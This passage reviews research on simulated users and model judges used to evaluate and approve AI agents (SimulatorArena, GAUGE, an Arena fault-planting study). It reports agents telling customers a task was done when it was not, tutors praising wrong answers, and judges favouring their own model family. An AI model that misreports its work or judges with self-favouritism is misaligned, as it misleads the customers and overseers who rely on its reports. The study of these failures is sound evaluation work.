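Most of the lost agreement in writing conversations appears only when the simulated user replaces the person, while in tutoring and for finished documents, most of it appears when only the rater is automated. These correlations do not show how many points each component adds. The judge's error with real users would be the difference between GPT-4o's and people's average ratings of the human conversations, but the researchers did not publish GPT-4o's average on the original scale. The rest of the inflation would be the behavioural gap plus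 the joint term. As in the Carnegie Mellon study, separating those two would require people to rate the simulated conversations.

The rater test also gives some reassurance that GPT-4o doesn't favour itself. GPT-4o rated itself highest as a tutor, but people and three of the other four models tested as raters also rated it highest. This test used only conversations with human users, so it can't show whether GPT-4o rates more generously when it has also written the user's messages, as it does in most of the simulations.

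In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), other researchers used the human conversations to test simulated users as raters. Simulated users trained to rate the assistant after each reply agreed with the human ratings better than untrained ones did. They rated existing human conversations, so the test measured their judgement but not how they would behave as users.

### Newer assistants are harder to tell apart

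The nine assistants that people rated date from 2024, and newer models have replaced them. The later set of 18, which included GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, is also out of date. Bodhwani and colleagues were testing GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

The high correlations for the 2024 models may not hold for a choice between current ones, because a correlation depends on how much the assistants differ. In tutoring, average human ratings ranged from 5.61 to 8.41, which made the order easy to recover. Among the 18 later assistants, 17 received simulated ratings between 8.82 and 9.10 for writing conversations. With differences this small, inflating some assistants' ratings more than others could change the ranking.

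## GAUGE: an audit of simulated users and judges used to approve releases

SimulatorArena compared automatic ratings with human ones. In September 2026, Bodhwani and colleagues asked instead whether using automatic ratings leads to choosing the right agent. Their audit, GAUGE, compares a release gate's choices with the results of the outcome check in τ²-bench.

The audit distinguishes two properties of a gate. A gate has *ranking validity* if it puts agents in the same order as the outcome check. It has *construct validity* if its score measures what it is supposed to measure, which here is whether the customer's task got done. For example, ranking a school's pupils at mathematics by height would give a fairly good order across all ages, because older pupils are taller and know more. But height doesn't measure mathematical ability at any age, and the order would be worthless within one class.

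GAUGE tested 25 agent configurations, made from fourteen language models from six providers, most of them run at two randomness settings. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user, the agents produced 3,691 usable transcripts of retail and airline tasks and succeeded in 59.8 per cent of them. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) then scored the transcripts from 1 to 7, with access to the tool calls and the customer's goal. Opus 4.8 was the main judge. A separate rater saw only the dialogue and scored how the conversation felt to a shopper. No person played the customer, so the audit measures the evaluative gap but not the agents' success with real users.

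### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

In one retail task, a simulated customer called Yusuf Rossi wants all his pending T-shirt orders changed to purple, size S, v-neck and polyester. The agent reports that both changes are complete, and the customer ends the chat satisfied. People who read the dialogue gave it 5.5 out of 7 on average. But the agent had left one pending order unchanged, so the reward was 0. The agent got 12 of its 13 tool calls right, and even the judge that could see the calls gave the conversation 7 out of 7.

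Three people rated 150 such transcripts without seeing the tool calls or the reward. An average of 5 or more counted as satisfactory. The published totals give these counts:

| | Task succeeded | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Rated satisfactory | 17 | 23 |
| Not rated satisfactory | 47 | 63 |

Of the 40 conversations that satisfied the raters, 23 had failed, a satisfied-but-failed rate of 57.5 per cent. In the whole sample, 57.3 per cent had failed, so a company learns nothing about whether the task got done from knowing that the raters were satisfied. The raters' accept rate was 27 per cent for both successes and failures, so *a* − *f* is zero.

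With only forty conversations, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 41 to 73 per cent. The full set of 150 ratings is stronger evidence. Their rank correlation with success was −0.15, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.01, so a useful positive relationship is unlikely. Ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return predicted success no better. The raters agreed well with one another, so carelessness does not explain the result.

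The study's design made a weak relationship likely, though. The instructions told raters to judge the feeling of being served, not the mechanics, and warned them that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. The simulated customers also had assigned personalities, which strongly affected ratings. The dialogue-only model's average ranged from 3.5 to 5.4 depending on the personality, and two personalities with the same success rate differed by 1.2 points. Some of the variation in the panel's ratings probably reflects how grumpy the customer was. The panel's ratings show that a reader's impression of a chat is a poor guide to its outcome, but not that customers can't tell whether they got what they asked for, because nobody asked the raters about that.

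### What a judge has to see

The judge that could see the tool calls and the goal did better than the panel. The table includes the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Rater | Failures in the sample (per cent) | Failures among accepted conversations (per cent) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, dialogue only | 57.3 | 57.5 | 0.44 |
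| Model, dialogue only | 40.2 | 32.7 | 0.49 |
| Main judge, with tool calls and goal | 40.2 | 20.0 | 0.73 |

At the cut-off of 5 out of 7, the main judge accepted 1,460 conversations, of which 292, or one in five, had failed. It accepted 20 per cent of the 1,485 failures and 53 per cent of the successes. The judge was strict overall, accepting about 40 per cent of conversations when 60 per cent had succeeded. A company that reported the share of accepted conversations would therefore understate its agents' success rate by about 20 percentage points.

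Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on the evidence it sees, not on how capable it is. Their comparison can't fully establish this, because the two model raters had different instructions as well as different evidence. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, separated the two. Mohammadi inserted single faults into correct runs of a scripted support desk. In one example, the agent refunds the right amount but skips the required eligibility check, which leaves the reply to the customer unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34 to 76 per cent of these hidden faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it wasn't distinguishing faulty runs from correct ones.

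When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all the hidden faults and none of 100 correct runs. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and correct runs fell from 100 to 69 percentage points. So evidence was essential, but the instructions mattered too. Capability also mattered, because a model with 8 billion parameters flagged all 100 correct runs with the same evidence and instructions.

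Customer-service transcripts are harder than this script. On τ²-bench, none of the judges Advani tried exceeded an AUC of 0.65. In every failure in Advani's test, the agent claimed success, whereas GAUGE also included failures that the agent admitted, which are easier to spot. That probably explains much of the gap from GAUGE's 0.73, though GAUGE's judges were also newer. Poor judges can also be too strict. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a judge that read full τ-bench transcripts called 97 per cent of the runs failures, including all 64 successes.

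### Why the same judge looked worse on the panel's sample

On the 150 transcripts that people rated, the main judge accepted 63, of which 30 had failed. That is 47.6 per cent, more than twice its rate of 20.0 per cent on the main set. Part of the reason is that the sample contained more failures. If an agent succeeds in a share *s* of conversations, the share of accepted conversations that failed is

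$$\frac{f(1-s)}{a\,s + f(1-s)}$$

This comes to about 33 per cent with the judge's accept rates from the main set (*a* = 0.53, *f* = 0.20) and the sample's success rate of 42.7 per cent. The larger number of failures therefore explains a rise from 20 to 33 per cent.

The remaining 14 points or so arise because the judge was more lenient on this sample. It accepted 35 per cent of the failures, compared with 20 per cent on the main set, while its true-accept rate hardly changed. The sample used different conversations, in which a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent, sometimes with deliberately damaging settings, served customers with assigned personalities. Favouritism towards a Claude agent is probably not the main cause, since GPT-5.5, which was given a cut-off of 4 because it marks lower, accepted 34 per cent of the same failures. A team that measures *f* on one set of conversations can't assume that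 it holds for another.

This dependence on the sample also weakens Bodhwani and colleagues' test. They chose 20 per cent as the highest satisfied-but-failed rate that a sound gate should have, and they report very small p-values for rates above it. But if agents failed only 15 per cent of their tasks, a judge that accepted everything would pass this test. The p-values show that a rate exceeds 20 per cent, but testing whether a rating carries information requires comparing that rate with the failure rate of the whole sample.

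### Choosing between near-equal agents

The main judge ranked the 25 agents in almost the same order as the outcome check, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The other three judges had correlations of 0.84 to 0.94. But the agents' success rates ranged from 28 to 87 per cent, so most were easy to tell apart. Release decisions more often involve comparing an agent with a slightly revised version of itself.

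Bodhwani and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of agents. In the 211 pairs whose success rates differed by 10 points or more, the judge preferred the agent with the lower rate only 0.9 per cent of the time. In the 87 pairs with a smaller difference, it did so 27 times, or 31 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for that figure runs from 11.6 to 50.0, and choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so the gate may be fairly good at close comparisons or no better than chance.

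The judge and the checker scored the same conversations, so luck in those conversations does not explain the disagreement. But the agent with the lower success rate is not always the worse agent, because each rate has a standard error of 3 to 6 points and a lead of a few points could easily reverse in a new run. Choosing the wrong agent in one of these pairs also lowers the success rate by less than 10 points, by definition. The greater danger is that a team takes a small rise in the gate's score as proof of progress.

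The dialogue-only rater preferred the lower-scoring agent in 30 per cent of near-equal pairs, about the same as the judge that saw the tool calls. Seeing the tool calls did help in the wide pairs, where the dialogue-only rater was wrong 10.4 per cent of the time.

### Why more judges did not help

Averaging all four judges produced 27 errors in the 87 near-equal pairs, as many as the main judge made alone. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this to the judges getting the same pairs wrong, so that their mistakes did not cancel out.

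GAUGE's counts suggest that the signals' errors overlap only partly. It compared five signals, including the dialogue-only rater, and at least one was wrong on 60 of the near-equal pairs. All five were wrong on only 4 of these 60, and exactly one was wrong on 22. Averaging may therefore have failed partly because it combined the better judges with weaker ones.

Other studies do support shared errors as a general problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each judge was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors, $\bar\rho$, was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

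$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4$$

So three judges from three companies gave little more independent evidence than one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel of nine, where the best single judge did better than the whole panel.

Bodhwani and colleagues got better results when they let the gate abstain if the difference between two agents' scores was small enough to be due to chance. Among the near-equal pairs that the gate still ranked, the error rate fell from 31 to 14.8 per cent. However, the gate left between half and two thirds of the near-equal pairs undecided. The 14.8 per cent estimate is also rough, because it is what 4 errors in 27 pairs would give.

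### Deliberately degraded agents

A good release gate should at least detect a broken agent. To test this, Bodhwani and colleagues ran one agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 12 settings, keeping its prompt and tools the same. Four versions had damaging limits, such as replies cut off after a few dozen words or conversations stopped after six steps. The table puts all ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

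| Version | Success rate | Main judge | Dialogue-only model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three good versions | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Four degraded versions | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Of these, the one stopped after six steps | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The version that was stopped after six steps never completed a task, yet people rated it higher than any of the three good versions. Each of its replies read well, and the conversation ended before anything visibly went wrong. Each version's human average comes from only about a dozen rated transcripts, so the exact order is unreliable, but the raters clearly did not recognise that this version always failed.

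The judge given the tool calls scored the degraded versions lower, although its score fell less than the success rate did. The two drops are hard to compare, because a rating of 0.21 does not mean that 21 per cent of tasks will succeed. The order of the scores is more informative. The judge gave every degraded version a lower average (at most 2.70 out of 7) than every working one (at least 4.07), so a minimum mark of 4 would have blocked all four degraded versions.

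The test software already records whether each conversation ended normally, and this free check caught these failures too. Across the 12 versions, its rank correlation with success was 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the judge, which costs about 60 cents per decision. But the damaged versions failed mainly because they hit their limits. In the main set, 96.5 per cent of the 1,485 failed conversations ended normally, so the check caught only about 52. It would have caught the agent that stopped after six steps but not the one that forgot a T-shirt order.

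### Replacing the simulated user

Bodhwani and colleagues also replaced the simulated user and kept everything else the same. On retail tasks with the 12 versions, the average success rate was 32 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer and 21 per cent with GPT-5.4. Among conversations that the judge accepted, the share of failures rose from 43.6 to 66.7 per cent.

Much of this rise follows from the lower success rate. With unchanged accept rates, the formula above would give about 58 per cent. The remaining 9 points suggest that the judge accepted failures relatively more often when GPT-5.4 played the customer. Such dependence could make the joint term positive. But with only 216 conversations per simulated user, the difference could easily be chance, and the comparison included no human users.

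The agents' ranking hardly depended on the simulated user. When GPT-5.4 played the customer for all 25 agents, the judge's rank correlation with success was 0.93, compared with 0.94 with the earlier simulated user. If the same agent ranks first with two different simulated users, that is therefore little evidence of how often it succeeds.

Giving the simulated customer a personality changed the success rate even more. The researchers used six personalities: cooperative, impatient and rude, distracted, anxious, terse, and a sceptical negotiator. The facts of each task stayed the same. On retail tasks, the average success rate across the 12 versions fell from 47 per cent with the standard simulated user to 27 per cent with the personalities. If the four degraded versions scored close to zero in both cases, the working ones fell from about 70 to 40 per cent.

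A company that tests only with a cooperative simulated customer will miss many failures. The 27 per cent is not necessarily more realistic, though, because personality prompts can make a simulation too hard, as they did in Kantharuban and Mueller's experiments. GAUGE included no real customers, so it can't show which of its two rates is closer to the truth.

### Judges and their own model family

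A judge's preference for agents from its own model family is difficult to measure, because a high score for such an agent may be deserved. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for others. This comparison was misleading, because the apparent favouritism had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the models. When they instead compared different judges' support for the same candidate, all four model families still received extra support from their own judge, between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points.

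Bodhwani and colleagues made the same kind of comparison. Opus 4.8 generally gives higher scores than GPT-5.5, and the gap was 0.75 points larger on the 7-point scale for agents based on Claude models than for other agents. With Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 as judges, the difference was 0.67 points. An extra 0.75 points could easily lift an agent above a fixed minimum score.

This figure compares two judges with each other, so it can't show which is biased. Opus 4.8 may score Claude agents too generously, or GPT-5.5 may score them too harshly. Both judges ranked the three GPT agents highest, but the outcome check ranked the two Opus 4.6 agents highest and the two GPT-5.4 agents seventh and ninth. So Opus 4.8 ranked the best Claude agents too low, even though it gave Claude agents more credit than GPT-5.5 did.

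Evidence from another field makes favouritism plausible. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each favoured its own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did.

### Whether the checker or the customer is right

GAUGE treats the outcome check as correct and satisfaction as misleading. In the Carnegie Mellon study, Zhou and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the checker and the people who had played the customers, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion about which to trust. In both studies, approval had little relation to the checker's verdict.

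The strongest cases for the outcome check are those where the customer is plainly mistaken. In a SimulatorArena tutoring conversation that Bodhwani and colleagues reprint, 11 players each pass a ball to every other player three times, and the student has to find the total number of passes. The tutor correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes, then congratulated the student on an answer of 165. The correct answer is 11 × 30 = 330, but the student rated the conversation 10 out of 10. The student had taken part in the conversation, so the high rating can't be blamed on someone who only read it. Yusuf Rossi's unchanged order is a similar case, and a real customer would discover the mistake when the wrong shirt arrived.

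The customer may be right when the checker disagrees, because the checker accepts only the outcomes its writers foresaw, and they sometimes revise their criteria. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, applied the newer criteria for τ²-bench's airline tasks to 800 old conversations. This changed the verdict in 77 of them, moved models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points, and made two models swap places. Liu also found that a public leaderboard had graded only about half of one agent's conversations on the original airline tasks. It counted the rest as failures because the agent had ended them in a way that never triggered the checker. Grading them raised the agent's success rate from 30 to 43 per cent on the tasks that involve the database.

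Errors in the checker probably don't account for the panel's result. If 10 per cent of GAUGE's verdicts were wrong at random, and raters' satisfaction really differed by 30 points between successes and failures (*a* − *f* = 0.30), the measured difference would still be about 24 points. Checker errors could more easily change the order of agents with nearly equal scores. About a third of GAUGE's main conversations were airline tasks, so a 7-point change in an agent's airline score would move its overall rate by about 2 points, enough to reverse the closest pairs.

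A checker that is sound for most tasks can still wrongly fail a conversation in which the customer accepted a sensible alternative. Rereading the 23 satisfactory but failed conversations alongside their database changes would show how many were of this kind. Until someone does, 57.5 per cent is the share of conversations satisfactory to readers that the checker failed, and the rate of real failures among them could be somewhat lower.

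### How a gate produces overconfidence

Satisfaction ratings don't show whether a task succeeded, even when a model reproduces human ratings well. On the panel's transcripts, Opus 4.8's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ratings, as high as the agreement among the people themselves. A team could reasonably use the model in place of human raters on the strength of that result, but it would trust its release gate too much if it treated the ratings as evidence of task success.

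A release gate with a good judge ranks strong agents above weak ones and detects broken versions, but this does not validate using its scores to set a minimum mark for release. In GAUGE, an agent based on Qwen3-32B succeeded in 37 per cent of its conversations and received an average of 5.60 out of 7 from the dialogue-only rater. A GPT-5.4 agent succeeded in 77 per cent and received 5.56. A minimum of 5.5 would have admitted 16 of the 25 agents, including five that failed more than 40 per cent of the time.

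An automated release decision can hide how close the comparison was. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a framework that uses its measurements to choose whether to promote, hold or roll back a release. The abstention result in GAUGE suggests that a close comparison should lead to a hold and a larger test, rather than promoting whichever version scored higher.

Bodhwani and colleagues recommend running the free completion check on every change and the judge on changes that need a closer look. They also recommend a full comparison with the outcome check whenever the judge, the simulated user or the range of candidates changes, or when the candidates are nearly equal. They tried to correct the gate's scores by weighting the personalities according to human ratings. This raised the rank correlation with success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used to fit the weights, but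 the correlation fell to 0.68 on personalities left out of the fit.

GAUGE included no live customers, but the Brazilian bank Nubank has screened agents in simulation and then tested them with live customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank tried 29 configurations of a card-support agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, then compared the chosen model with the existing one in a live experiment. The share of customers who finished without asking for human support rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. An earlier agent developed with the same method scored 36.69 points higher than the agent it replaced on a satisfaction measure based on customers' willingness to recommend the service.

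These results are good evidence that simulation can help find better agents. Nubank used it to decide what to test on customers, not what to release to everyone. But both live measures share the weakness GAUGE exposed. A customer who leaves believing a new card is on its way counts as served without human help, and may give a high rating, even if the agent never ordered the card. The live experiments also compared only agents that had passed screening, so they can't show how many good candidates the simulation rejected.

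## The Arena study: simulated users told to approve broken work

Someone asked an AI agent for a YouTube channel package with a name, a description, a logo and a banner. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues at UCLA and at Arena, a company that ranks AI models by people's votes, replayed the request with a simulated user and two other agents. One agent drew the logo and banner and saved them as image files. The other only wrote prompts to paste into an image generator and delivered no files. The simulated user called both packages "perfect".

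This simulated user was lenient although nobody had told it to be. In a November 2026 study, the researchers planted this fault and nine others in simulated users to test whether existing quality measures would detect them.

### One session, two replays

The study starts from real sessions in which people worked with agents on web apps, games, designs and similar projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each finished session to write a profile of the person, covering what they wanted, their firm requirements, their manner and what would satisfy them. GPT-5.6 Terra then played that person with a newly assigned agent, beginning with the person's real first message and files. It could inspect much of what the agent produced and was instructed to accept work only if the evidence supported the agent's claims.

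This is the normal replay. The altered replay has the same source session, first message, files and agent, but the researchers change one thing about the simulated user. Each replay gets a fresh copy of the agent and its own workspace, so the two conversations can develop differently. If a measure gives the normal replay a score of $s_C$ and the altered one $s_p$, the paired decrease is

$$d = s_C - s_p$$

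The researchers count a fault as detected if the 95 per cent interval for the average decrease lies entirely above zero. As a second test, they compare groups of 100 sessions, drawn 200 times. A suite of measures counts as detecting a fault if any of its measures passes either test.

Planting faults helps because the right answer is then known. When a simulated user only differs from a person, it is often unclear whether the difference matters.

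### Ten planted faults

The researchers adapted three existing suites, from SimulatorArena, *VISTA* and *SWE-Together*. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) is a toolkit for testing customer-facing agents. Its model judge reads the simulated user's brief and the conversation, then decides whether the messages fit the user's goal, profile and knowledge. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 109 programming tasks rebuilt from recorded coding sessions. It measures how fully the simulated user passes on the original person's requests and counts how often the user corrects the agent.

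| Planted fault | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together | New suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves broken work | yes | no | no | yes |
| Favours one agent | no | no | no | yes |
| Reveals everything at once | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stops early | no | no | yes | yes |
| Stays dissatisfied whatever the agent does | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pursues a different goal | no | yes | no | yes |
| Loses its list of requirements | no | no | yes | yes |
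| Writes in a different style | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Helps the agent debug | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Switches language | yes | yes | no | yes |
| **Detected** | **6** | **5** | **6** | **10** |

A user with the first fault accepts whatever the agent delivers, even with errors or missing requirements, and asks for the next item. It stays polite and on task. Its instructions also require it to send at least six messages, so this fault lowers the user's standards without shortening the conversation.

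To create favouritism, the researchers told the simulated user to excuse one chosen agent's errors, accept its imperfect work and give it warmer feedback. The other agents still had normal users. Bodhwani and colleagues measured favouritism in model judges, but here the bias enters the conversation before any judge reads it.

A simulated user may state all its requirements and standards in its first two messages, so the agent never has to ask for them. Lu and colleagues show how this can hide a weakness in the agent. When one of their simulated customers gave a shop's agent only the order number it had asked for, the agent wrongly concluded that the order could not be found, but the return went through when another customer volunteered extra account details. In *UserProxyBench*, early disclosure saved the agent about one tool call on average in successful conversations.

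This fault also appeared in normal replays. While setting up a voice assistant, a real user chose a Colombian voice, had trouble with it and later asked for a Mexican one. The simulated user asked for the Mexican voice straight away, probably because its profile summarised the whole session, including what the person had learned.

The researchers made a simulated user stop early by limiting it to half as many messages as the real person had written, with a minimum of two and a maximum of 15. This gave it fewer chances to inspect the work and ask for corrections.

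Together, the three existing suites caught nine of the ten faults. All three missed favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. The new suite detected it through *Kendall's τ*, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Favouritism lowered the τ between the simulated ranking and a reference ranking by 0.04, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.08. For a ranking based on SimulatorArena's ratings, the decrease was 0.03 and the interval just reached zero, so the new suite's detection and SimulatorArena's miss were nearly the same result on this test.

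### Higher scores for users who approve broken work

The researchers also asked whether a measure could screen out bad simulations. They used the *AUROC*, the same statistic as the AUC in GAUGE. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen group of normal replays scores higher than a randomly chosen group containing altered ones. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the measure separates the two kinds of group almost perfectly but gives higher scores to the groups with altered replays.

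The table shows the results for approval of broken work, by how many replays in the altered group had the fault. For each existing suite, it gives the measure that did best when every replay was altered.

| Measure | 10% altered | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA, consistency with knowledge | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| SWE-Together, staying within the original requests | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
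| SimulatorArena, similarity of writing | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| New suite, mix of user actions | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

VISTA's 0.01 means that groups of approving users nearly always scored higher than groups of normal ones. The bias was modest in single conversations, where the normal replay won about 40 per cent of comparisons (counting ties as half), but averaging over 100 sessions made it decide nearly every comparison.

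The bias probably arises because the VISTA judge does not check the agent's work. An objection that a logo is missing may seem to go beyond the simulated user's brief, while "great, now the banner" gives the judge little to flag. *ARGUS* checks for a "Yes-Man", its term for a simulated user that confirms a wrong detail, such as an email address it was never given. That check needs only the user's brief and the conversation, but a judge has to look at the app to recognise that a user has approved a broken one.

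When the researchers combined each existing suite's measures into one score, all three composites had an AUROC of 0.00 on fully altered groups, partly because of how the researchers had adapted the suites. Approving users made about seven fewer corrections per session, and the adapted SWE-Together score rises as corrections fall. Wu and colleagues designed the correction count to evaluate the agent, and they check the simulated user with a separate measure. Across the seven models they tested, the count's correlation with the success rate was −0.92, so stronger agents needed less correction. The VISTA adaptation kept the three consistency measures but left out the toolkit's count of agent failures, which an approving user might have lowered.

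Using composite scores like these to select simulations is still risky. If making few complaints raises a simulated user's score, selection will favour users who never complain.

### Agents, populations and individuals

The new suite measures simulated users at three levels, because a user can be realistic in one way and useless in another.

The first level concerns agent rankings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels the user's reactions in each conversation, and the satisfaction total is

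$$s = N_{\text{accept}} + N_{\text{stop}} - N_{\text{correct}} - N_{\text{reject}}$$

Requests for more work and changes of direction count as zero. Every ending adds a point, whether the user leaves satisfied or gives up. The researchers divide each agent's total by its number of labelled reactions, rank the agents by this average and compare the ranking with a reference ranking.

The second level compares simulated users with real ones as populations. Its four measures cover the mix of actions (such as reporting a bug or adding a task), the form of the conversation (including message length and number of turns), the share of information that comes from the user, and the reaction to errors. For this last measure, the researchers calculate how much more often users object after an agent error than at other times:

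$$\Delta = P(\text{user objects} \mid \text{error}) - P(\text{user objects} \mid \text{no error})$$

Reporting a bug, asking for a change and switching to another task all count as objections. The score is highest when simulated and real users react alike:

$$\text{score} = 100\left(1 - \frac{\lvert \Delta_{\text{sim}} - \Delta_{\text{real}} \rvert}{2}\right)$$

Suppose real users object in 60 per cent of their replies after an error and 35 per cent otherwise, so Δ is 0.25. A simulated user that ignores errors, objecting equally often in both cases, has a Δ of 0 but still scores 87.5.

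The third level checks whether each simulated user keeps the original person's goal, requirements and persona, including their standards for judging work. In one normal replay, the real user had chosen alternate history as the topic of a YouTube channel, but the simulated user chose internet mysteries. VISTA's goal measure and SWE-Together's measure of preserved requests both gave this replay the maximum score, while the new suite flagged a major change of goal. In another, a simulated user whose profile asked for an 8K image noticed that the agent's image was much smaller, but dropped the requirement and approved the file.

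### How strong the new suite's result is

The ten out of ten comes from a test that the suite's designers wrote. They chose the faults and the measures with the same failures in mind, and some match closely. For example, one fault is losing requirements, and one measure is whether requirements are preserved. A fairer test would use faults that other researchers planted without knowing the suite.

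The scoring rule also favours a suite with more measures, and the new suite has eight main ones to VISTA's three. If each measure had an independent 2.5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a harmless change would count as detected 18 per cent of the time with the new suite and 7 per cent with VISTA. None of the ten alterations was harmless, so the study couldn't measure how often each suite raises a false alarm. Most of the new suite's detections are too clear to be chance, but the difference between six and ten detections is partly due to the number of measures in each suite.

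The new suite has a more serious weakness in detecting approval of broken work. Its mix-of-actions measure separated the groups perfectly when every user approved everything, but gave the wrong answer when only 10 to 50 per cent of the replays were altered. None of the suite's four population measures beat guessing in those mixed groups, while SimulatorArena's writing measure did somewhat better.

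The reversal probably happens because normal simulated users complain more than real people do. Suppose real users report problems in 20 per cent of their messages, normal simulated users in 30 per cent and approving users in 5 per cent. A half-and-half group would average 17.5 per cent, which is closer to real people than the normal group is. The average ends up further away only when nearly all the users approve everything. Mixing users who complain too much with users who complain too little can therefore make a population look realistic. Stopping early had a similar effect. Normal simulated users wrote more messages than people did, so cutting them short raised the population scores.

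The measure of reactions to errors should have been the most useful here, but it usually scored approving users higher than normal ones, by 6.7 points on average. It detects errors from signs such as a crashed command or an error message, and an agent that leaves out the banner produces no such sign.

Mixed groups matter because an ordinary simulated user is unlikely to approve everything. In *UserProxyBench*, 24.4 per cent of successful conversations contained some breach of the user's instructions, but only 134 failures in 2,618 conversations fell into the category that includes accepting an inadequate result.

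The suite did better with individual users. On average, its persona measure scored approving users lower than their normal counterparts, partly because the approving users departed from the original person's standards. But an average difference over hundreds of pairs is of limited use for judging a single conversation. For five other faults, a persona threshold strict enough to reject 95 per cent of the altered replays would also have rejected 90 per cent of the normal ones.

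Human raters also found the faults hard to spot. When they had to pick out the altered replay in a pair, they scored 66 per cent when the fault was approval of broken work and 53 per cent when it was favouritism. An "unsure" answer earned half credit.

The evidence on favouritism is stronger than the small change in τ suggests. When every replay of the favoured agent was altered, the new ranking measure had an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.64 for the best existing measure. When 10 per cent were altered, its AUROC was only 0.55. For the existing suites, the comparison used only their scores for users and conversations, so it doesn't show how well a ranking based on SimulatorArena's ratings would have done.

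The reference ranking comes from about 1,000 real sessions per agent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the reactions in both those sessions and the simulated ones. If it mistakes a resigned "ok" for acceptance, it will probably do so in both, and the two rankings will agree partly because they share the error. Human labels for a sample of reactions would show how large this effect is. Even with perfect labels, the ranking would show only which agents satisfied their users, and GAUGE found that raters' satisfaction did not indicate whether the task had succeeded.

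### Six simulated users on 351 real sessions

The researchers then applied their suite to six simulated users, which all replayed the same 351 sessions with nine agents. Three of these users relied on the researchers' own profile method, each with a different model. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three levels.

| Simulated user | Agent ranking | Population | Individual | Overall |
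|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile method, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile method, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile method, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS, 9 billion parameters | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

None of the simulated users led at all three levels. SimulatorArena's user ranked the agents most accurately, with a τ of 0.67, putting 30 of the 36 pairs in the same order as the reference. Sonnet 5 had a τ of 0.44, or 26 pairs. With nine agents, random rankings would give τ a standard deviation of 0.27, so a four-pair lead is weak evidence that one simulated user is better. The overall scores of 70 and 69 are effectively a tie.

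The table compares combinations of method and model, so it can't show which methods are best. Sonnet 5 may also benefit from being in the same model family as the judge, which also wrote the profiles. MIMESIS came last, but it received only a goal and the agent's text, and its developers built it mainly to train agents. In *MIMESIS*, agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine unfamiliar simulated users.

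Terra's scores show how a demanding user can still make a task easier. Terra included code in its messages 3.46 times as often as real people did. In one session, a real user complained that a video game overlay wasn't updating. Terra, playing the same person, pointed out the programming mistake and told the agent how to fix it.

### How approval joins the two gaps

When a user approves bad work, the agent loses its chance to correct the mistake, which is part of the behavioural gap. The approval also stays in the transcript, where a judge may treat it as evidence of success, which widens the evaluative gap.

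Suppose an agent gets 50 of 100 tasks right at the first attempt. Real users notice some of the mistakes, and their objections lead to 10 repairs, so the human baseline is 60 per cent. An approving simulated user notices nothing, and true success in the simulation stays at 50. The judge accepts 95 per cent of successes with either kind of user. It accepts 30 per cent of failures with real users but 80 per cent when the user has praised the work. The reported score is then

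$$0.95 \times 50 + 0.80 \times 50 = 87.5 \text{ per cent}$$

This is 27.5 points too high. The behavioural gap is −10 points, because fewer tasks succeed, and the judge's error with real users is +9. The joint term is therefore +28.5, more than the entire inflation. A rule-based checker would report 50 per cent for the same conversations, so an approving user can lower the agent's score from a checker and greatly raise its score from a judge that trusts the user.

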